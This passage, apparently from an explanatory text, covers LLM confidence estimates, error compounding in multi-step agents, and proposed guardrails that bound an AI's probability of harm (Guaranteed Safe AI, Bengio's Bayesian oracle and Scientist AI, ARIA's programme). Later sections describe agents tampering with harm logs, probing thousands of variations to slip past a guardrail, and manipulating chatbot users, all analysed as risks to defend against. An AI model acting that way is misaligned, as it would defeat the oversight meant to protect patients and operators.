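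For ordinary explanations, the researchers compared how well the models' probabilities and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, using the AUROC:

| Model | Model's probabilities | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they generally thought the answers more accurate than they were. The size of that overestimate may be specific to the experiment, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. Only 50% to 63% of the answers were right, and participants had little reason to expect such a hard mix. The choice of questions doesn't explain why the models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones so much better than readers did.

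Other groups saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", in a long version, a short version, or with no reasoning. Both wording and length strongly affected trust, but longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. A company that trains its chatbot to give longer answers could therefore raise users' confidence without making the chatbot more accurate.

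Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. For these responses, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. As in Zhang and colleagues' income experiment, people who can't answer the question themselves gain little from learning that the model may be wrong, unless they can look the answer up or ask someone else.

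### Deleting the doubtful claims

A long answer may contain 20 claims, and one percentage for all of them isn't much help. Conformal methods can instead remove the least certain claims until the rest meets a stated error rate. Suppose a developer wants at least 90% of answers to contain no false claims:

1. Collect answers to 99 questions, split each answer into separate claims, and give every claim a confidence, such as the share of repeated answers that support it.
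2. Have experts mark each claim true or false.
3. For each answer, record the highest confidence of any false claim, or 0 if all the claims are true.
4. Sort the 99 recorded values and let q be the 90th smallest, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
5. In each new answer, delete every claim with a confidence of q or less.

If the new question is exchangeable with the other 99, there is at least a 90% probability that every false claim in its answer has a confidence of q or less, in which case the rule deletes them all. This follows from the same ranking argument that gives conformal prediction intervals. As with those intervals, a poor model doesn't break the guarantee, but unreliable confidences make q high, and the rule then also deletes many true claims.

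Suppose q is 0.8, and a model makes four claims about a painkiller: that it reduces fever (0.95), that patients should take it with food (0.9), that the daily limit is six tablets (0.7) and that people with kidney disease should avoid it (0.4). The user sees only the first two, because the others score below q. If the warning about kidney disease is true, deleting it could hurt somebody, but the deletion doesn't count as an error because the guarantee covers only false statements.

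An empty answer also counts as free of errors. If the rule deletes everything from 300 of 1,000 answers, all 100 permitted failures could be among the other 700. The error rate among answers that still contain text would then be about 14%, not 10%.

The guarantee weakens when the mix of cases changes, as it does for the hospital's intervals. If 5% of edited answers about well-known subjects and 55% of those about obscure subjects contain an error, the overall error rate is 10% when a tenth of the questions are about obscure subjects, but 30% when half are. Such a shift is plausible because people need a chatbot less for facts everybody knows.

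A developer who can measure the new mix of subjects could reweight the calibration questions, as Tibshirani and colleagues did for prediction intervals. Reweighting can't help with questions of a kind missing from the calibration set. DNV gives the example of a model trained on data up to 2023 and asked for the 2025 emission standards for shipping. Repeated answers might all agree on the old standards, which would give a false claim high confidence. A calibration set that experts marked in 2023 would contain no such failures.

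Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over whole answers, judged by the experts' standard, not the chance that a particular sentence is true.

### Fifty steps in a row

An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, such as searching, running code and sending messages. If an agent has to get 50 steps right, and each has an independent 98% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is

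0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%.

For a 90% chance of finishing without an error, each step would need to succeed 99.8% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, a task whose 50 steps each succeed 98% of the time could have an overall success rate anywhere from 0 to 98%. The rate is 98% if the agent fails every step on 2% of tasks and performs the others perfectly. It is 0 if every task has exactly one failed step, with the failures spread evenly over the 50 positions.

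Real agents probably fall in between. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an early mistake can carry through later steps and become almost impossible to locate from the final output. An agent can also notice and fix an error, so the task can still succeed after a failed step.

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats the whole sequence of steps as the object of the estimate, and discusses several ways to combine the confidences of single steps. They can give very different results:

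| Confidence of the steps | Product | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 at 98% | 36% | 98% | 98% |
| 49 at 99%, one at 50% | 31% | 50% | 98% |

Averaging the confidence values of individual steps hides a weak step, taking the lowest value ignores the number of steps, and multiplying the values assumes that the steps are independent. Two methods from 2025 try to refine these approaches. SAUP weights steps according to the situation, and UProp separates the uncertainty of the current decision from the uncertainty inherited from earlier ones.

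*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tests how well methods designed for single answers predict whether an agent will succeed. It compares token probabilities, the model's assessment of its own work, and agreement among reruns of the same task, using five models and 478 tasks. More than half of the tasks are simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company.

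The results for token probabilities depended heavily on which steps were used. For one model on the phone company's tasks, the AUROC was 0.23 using only the first step and 0.73 averaging over all the steps. A score of 0.23 means that failed attempts usually had higher confidence than successful ones. Many of these results have wide intervals, so the exact values matter less than the size of the difference. Self-assessment was the best of the methods that need little compute in most settings, and agreement among reruns was often the best overall. No type of method was reliable for every model and every kind of task.

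Agreement also has a practical drawback for agents, because repeating a task can repeat its real effects. Bouchard and Chauhan ran each task three extra times, which is harmless with a simulated customer but not when the agent is cancelling real flights. The developer would need a safe copy of the booking system for the extra runs, and the copy might differ from the real one.

Confidence that an agent reports only at the end of a task can also come too late to prevent harm. If the agent pays a false invoice at step 12, a low score at step 50 won't stop the payment. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* calls a final score "diagnostically too late" and argues for estimating uncertainty during the task. These estimates would be most valuable just before steps that the agent can't undo, when a low score could pause the task so that a person can step in.

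Checking an agent's work after each step may help more than estimating its uncertainty. If the checks caught and corrected nine in ten errors, the failure rate per step would fall from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance of completing all 50 independent steps would rise from 36% to about 90%. This works only if the checks can catch the errors the agent makes, and a second copy of the same model, used as the checker, may miss them.

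## Proposed bounds on the probability that an AI does harm

If a model fails none of a thousand safety tests, testers can put an upper bound on its average failure rate in similar cases. Some researchers instead want an upper bound on the probability of harm from each action. Before an AI acted, a separate system would calculate this bound and block the action if the bound was too high. This is the most demanding form of the requirement for uncertainty estimates, because the bound would have to hold for actions that nobody has tried.

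### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts:

- The *world model* predicts how the AI's actions will affect the world.
- The *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* checks the AI against the specification and produces a guarantee that other people can audit.

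A *quantitative guarantee* can be a proof that the AI will never violate the specification, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computing time. All three hold only relative to the world model. If the model had assumed that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, a verifier could have produced a valid proof that Uber's car in Tempe would never hit a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution.

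They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if somebody managed to build it:

| Part | A low level | A middle level | The top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the guarantee covers every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
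| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a calculation that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to check |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much it has left unchecked.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide such a bound. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. If anything, they overestimate what testing can show. They suggest that if a self-driving car drives a million miles without an intervention, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But by the rule of three, showing that with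 95% confidence would take about 3 million miles without an intervention.

### Three theories about a pump

The verifier needs a way to bound the risk when nobody knows which model of the world is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose one. They call each candidate model a *theory*, written τ. A theory gives a probability to every possible observation and to harm from every possible action. Each theory starts with a *prior* weight P(τ), and the observations z₁ to zₙ change it to a *posterior* weight:

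P(τ | data) = P(τ) × P_τ(z₁) × … × P_τ(zₙ) / (the same product summed over all theories).

Theories that predicted the data well gain weight, and the others lose it. (This simple product is for independent observations.)

Suppose an AI agent plans to update the software of a pump that is giving a patient a drug, and harm means the pump stops. Three theories start with equal weight. The hospital's data had a probability of 0.45 under theory A, 0.04 under B and 0.01 under C. Dividing each by their total of 0.5 gives posterior weights of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02.

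| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance that the pump stops | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the update suits this pump | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B: it sometimes clashes with the network | 8% | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| C: it overloads the pump's old processor | 2% | 30% | 0.60% |

The average risk is 0.73%. If the hospital blocks any action with a risk above 1%, a guardrail that uses the average permits the update, but one that uses the highest estimate from any plausible theory, 30%, blocks it.

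Bengio and colleagues explain the choice by imagining a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows who. If that member is in the minority, a vote can go badly wrong. The committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm can't be lower than the right member's estimate, so it is a safe upper bound. Since some members are wiser than others, the guardrail should ignore theories that are very implausible given the data.

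The average is also defensible, because 0.73% is the correct probability of failure for this pump if the posterior weights are right. A hospital that always refused such risks would forgo many useful updates. The defence is weaker when the agent wants to update 100 pumps, because the failures would occur together, as in the imaginary stockpile of identical weapons. C has a 2% chance of being true, and if it is, about 30 pumps stop. A hospital might refuse that risk even though the expected number of failures is only 0.73.

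### What the theorems promise

The simpler theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. The theories must be distinct, there must be a finite or countable number of them, and the true one must have a prior weight above zero. With enough data, the true theory then becomes and remains the one with the most weight. Let h(τ) be the chance of harm under theory τ. The guardrail picks the theory τ̃ with the highest product of weight and harm, which is C in the example. The bound follows in three steps:

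1. By the choice of τ̃, P(τ̃ | data) × h(τ̃) ≥ P(true | data) × h(true).
2. Once the true theory has the most weight, P(true | data) ≥ P(τ̃ | data).
3. Therefore h(τ̃) ≥ h(true), so the risk under τ̃ is an upper bound on the real risk.

The theorem doesn't show how much data is enough. An operator can't tell whether the true theory has already become the most probable one, so they can't know when to start relying on the guarantee.

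Independence is also unrealistic for an AI agent, because its own actions affect what it observes next. The second theorem drops that assumption. Its proof uses the fact that one divided by the true theory's weight doesn't rise on average. With three equally weighted theories, this quantity starts at 3, and the chance that it ever reaches 60 is at most 3/60, or 5%. So with at least 95% probability, the true theory's weight never falls below 1/60. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times its prior weight.

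The guardrail now ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept, and

real risk ≤ highest risk under any theory kept.

This guarantee covers every action at every time, so δ is the chance that the bound ever fails, not a separate chance of failure for each action.

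In the pump example, the guardrail keeps all three theories and blocks the update when α = 0.01. The guarantee is then just under 97%, since δ must be more than 3 × 0.01. When α = 0.05, the guardrail drops C, calculates a risk of 0.5% and permits the update, but the guarantee falls to just under 85%.

With a threshold of 1% and δ = 3%, a permitted action could therefore do harm with a probability of up to about 4%, which is the 3% chance that the bound has failed plus the 1% risk that the threshold allows. An operator who wanted the total below one in a million would need a δ below one in a million and an even smaller α, so the guardrail would have to account for very improbable theories.

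### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features paid. The agent knew the features and learned about the list from its rewards, which also varied by chance. There were only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, so the computer could calculate the probability of each one exactly. A reward above a certain limit blew up the machine and ended the game, which otherwise lasted 25 turns. Because the agent sought high rewards, its aim could conflict with safety, as a company's pursuit of profit can.

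The experiment tested four kinds of guardrail, each over 10,000 games at several risk thresholds. One used the average risk, two were based on the theorems, and one used the true theory, which would not be known in practice.

- The average guardrail had no explosions at low thresholds. At higher ones it had many, and generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.
- The guardrail from the second theorem depended strongly on α. With α near 0 it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1 it blocked little and the machine often exploded. In between it behaved much like the average guardrail, sometimes with more explosions and less reward.
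- The guardrail from the first theorem was also very cautious, although its assumption of independent data was false.
- Even the cheating guardrail had many explosions when it permitted risks of up to 10% per turn. At 10% on every turn, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

The theorem is of little use for the middle settings of α. Each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and an α above 1/1,024 gives no guarantee at all. The guardrail still overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem required, but that overall rate is misleading. A large α usually produced an underestimate for actions with a true risk of 50%, so the overestimates must have come mainly from safer actions. A hospital has the same problem when its 90% intervals fail for rare patients, but the guardrail fails on the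 actions it is meant to stop.

The experiment shows that a bound can be calculated and that extreme caution prevents explosions, but it doesn't show that the agent can still do much at a setting that gives a useful guarantee.

### Scientist AI

In 2025 Bengio proposed *Scientist AI*, a system to make such predictions for the real world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as a model that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It could help researchers and monitor AI agents. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will first monitor systems such as Claude and Gemini and block actions whose estimated risk is too high. In September 2026,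 LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany.

The main result so far is theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a safety argument for the *Predictor*, the part of Scientist AI that makes predictions. Two features of its training are meant to keep it honest. The training data record most texts as claims that somebody made, so that the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. The training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after the prediction is released.

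The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer. It uses the Predictor's probability, which approximates an average over theories, so in this respect it is closer to the average guardrail of 2024 than to the cautious one. It relies on a conservative threshold for extra caution. Suppose the pump has a 0.1% chance of stopping without the update. With the update, the average risk is 0.73%, so the odds are about seven times as high, and a guardrail that tolerated a tenfold increase would permit the update.

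The central theorem of the 2026 paper bounds something else, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Developers can group possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any such group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of harm would be at most one in 10,000.

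Nobody can calculate R or C directly. The argument that R is tiny is that a Predictor would have to make many coordinated errors to do harm. To manipulate 100 users of a mental-health chatbot over 100 risky messages each, it would have to misjudge 10,000 messages in the same direction. If each misjudgement had an independent chance of 1%, the chance of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues offer this calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors may not be independent, because a Predictor with one mistaken idea about manipulation could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. They suggest testing the claim that R is tiny by searching for dangerous Predictors among trained ones, which could refute the claim by finding many but couldn't prove it.

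The theorem also does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, such as a Predictor letting the pump stop because its data included no old processors. A hospital would need protection from both ignorance about the world, which the 2024 bounds address, and hidden aims in the Predictor, which the 2026 bound addresses.

LawZero presents the result as evidence that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. This fairly describes the design, but no trained system has yet shown it. The paper specifies what processing the training texts must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for doing it. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

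### Safeguarded AI turns to software

The other large programme, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, aimed to develop quantitative safety guarantees. ARIA, a UK government agency that funds ambitious research, set aside £59 million for it. David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, directed the programme. One part was to build a language and software for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. Another was to fund a team to develop the machine learning needed to use these tools.

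In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had stopped choosing that team shortly before applications closed. AI models had been improving so fast that Dalrymple expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without a dedicated project, and thought ARIA would probably select no applicant. ARIA moved the effort to the language and software. Nora Ammann has since taken over from Dalrymple, and ARIA expects the first uses to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove widely used software and hardware correct. ARIA's examples include software that contains AI agents and code on millions of Android devices.

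These aims are useful and much easier to specify than harm in general. A proof that a program never writes outside its own memory can be checked line by line, but it doesn't bound the probability that an AI using the program hurts someone. ARIA's change of direction suggests that guarantees will come first for components with precise rules, for which engineers have used formal proofs for decades.

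### A theory that nobody included

Both 2024 theorems assume that the true theory is among those considered. Suppose the update makes pumps stop at midnight on 31 December, and no theory includes this. Data from the rest of the year would fit theory A perfectly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the weight moves to the theories closest to the truth. But these are the theories that best predict the data, which include nothing from 31 December, and A would still put the risk that night at 0.1%.

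One of three replies from Dalrymple and colleagues is that the world model can include the chance that it is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ probability of being safe in reality. With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%. This approach makes the uncertainty explicit, but somebody still has to estimate ε, and it is hard to predict how often unforeseen things will happen.

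A second argument is that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI would need one to carry out a complicated plan against humanity. Even if they are possible, the verifier may not have one. An agent can also do harm without understanding the world at all, for example by accidentally stopping a pump.

The last reply is the most convincing because every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and those in a world model are at least written down. Engineers can then monitor them. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that checks while driving whether its assumptions still hold and switches to a simpler backup if they don't. Because a bound depends on its assumptions, users should read "risk below 1%" as "below 1% if one of these theories is true", and the list of theories should come with the number.

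### What counts as harm

Harm from an AI's advice is harder to define than a mechanical failure, such as a pump stopping. A substitute that is easy to measure, such as the number of complaints, may stop tracking harm once an AI optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or starting with narrow ones, such as a requirement that a DNA synthesiser provably can't make certain pathogens. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues would let the definition of "harm" also differ between the theories.

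The cautious rule can guard against an agent that tampers with the record of harm. For example, harm might mean an injured patient in one theory and an entry in the hospital's incident log in another. As long as the log is accurate, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of data can separate them, and the rule keeps both if α is small enough. If the agent then proposes an action that would disable the log, the second theory predicts no harm because nothing would be recorded. The first can count the tampering itself as harm, and the cautious rule uses the higher of the two probabilities. This protection applies only to the first attempt, because once tampering succeeds, the false log becomes data that favours the wrong theory.

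### Too many theories, and an agent looking for gaps

The slot machine example had 1,024 theories. A hundred yes-or-no unknowns would give about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to evaluate one by one. Before each action, the guardrail must also find the plausible theory that predicts the highest probability of harm. The usual approach is to train a neural network to approximate the posterior, with accuracy that improves as computing power grows. This reaches level 6 on the verifier scale, but strong guarantees require level 8. An operator who stops training after a week needs to know how large the remaining error is.

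An agent can also exploit the guardrail's errors. If the guardrail wrongly allows one harmful action in 1,000, an agent that tries 3,000 harmful variations has a 95% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the results are independent. The agent needn't be malicious, because any search for profitable actions tends to find those whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. To do so, it would have to be about as intelligent as the system it oversees, and the paper questions why anyone would then use the untrusted system. One possible answer is that judging a proposed action may take less work than inventing it. This is clearly true of mathematical proofs, which a short program can check, but much less clear for a medical treatment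 or a business plan, where the judge has to predict what will happen.

### When the safe choice is to act

A very cautious guardrail may block everything, because among thousands of theories that fit the data, some will predict harm from almost any action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest letting the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. More data can also help. If the hospital updated two spare pumps and neither stopped, the weight of theory C would fall from 2% to just under 1%. With α = 0.01, the guardrail would then exclude C, and its bound would fall from 30% to 0.5%. This sudden drop is uncomfortable because C is still almost 1% likely.

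Blocking can also do harm. Suppose the old software leaves the pump open to attack, with a 2% chance that somebody stops the pump. The average of 0.73% then favours the update, but the cautious rule still blocks it because of theory C. The 2026 paper assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative option. It says that other situations need separate analysis, and such situations are common in medicine.

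### Many small risks

Even a guardrail that uses the true risk of every action can permit a series of low-risk actions that ends in disaster, as the cheating guardrail did. If each of n permitted actions has a risk of at most p, the total risk is at most n × p, whether or not the risks are independent. For this bound to guarantee a total risk of at most 1% over 25 turns, the limit per turn would have to be 0.04%, not 10%.

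The 2026 design has the same problem with odds. If each of 100 answers raised the natural log of the odds of harm by 0.1, and the effects added up, the odds would rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A one-in-a-million risk would become a 2% risk without any single answer looking dangerous. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment, and suggest dividing it among the answers or keeping a running budget. They leave how to do this in practice to future work.

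A budget makes the guardrail stricter the more the agent does. If a hospital's agent took 1,000 actions a day and the hospital would tolerate one harmful action a year on average, it would have to limit the risk of each action to about one in 365,000. Even under theory A, the most reassuring of the three, updating a pump has a one in 1,000 risk of harm.
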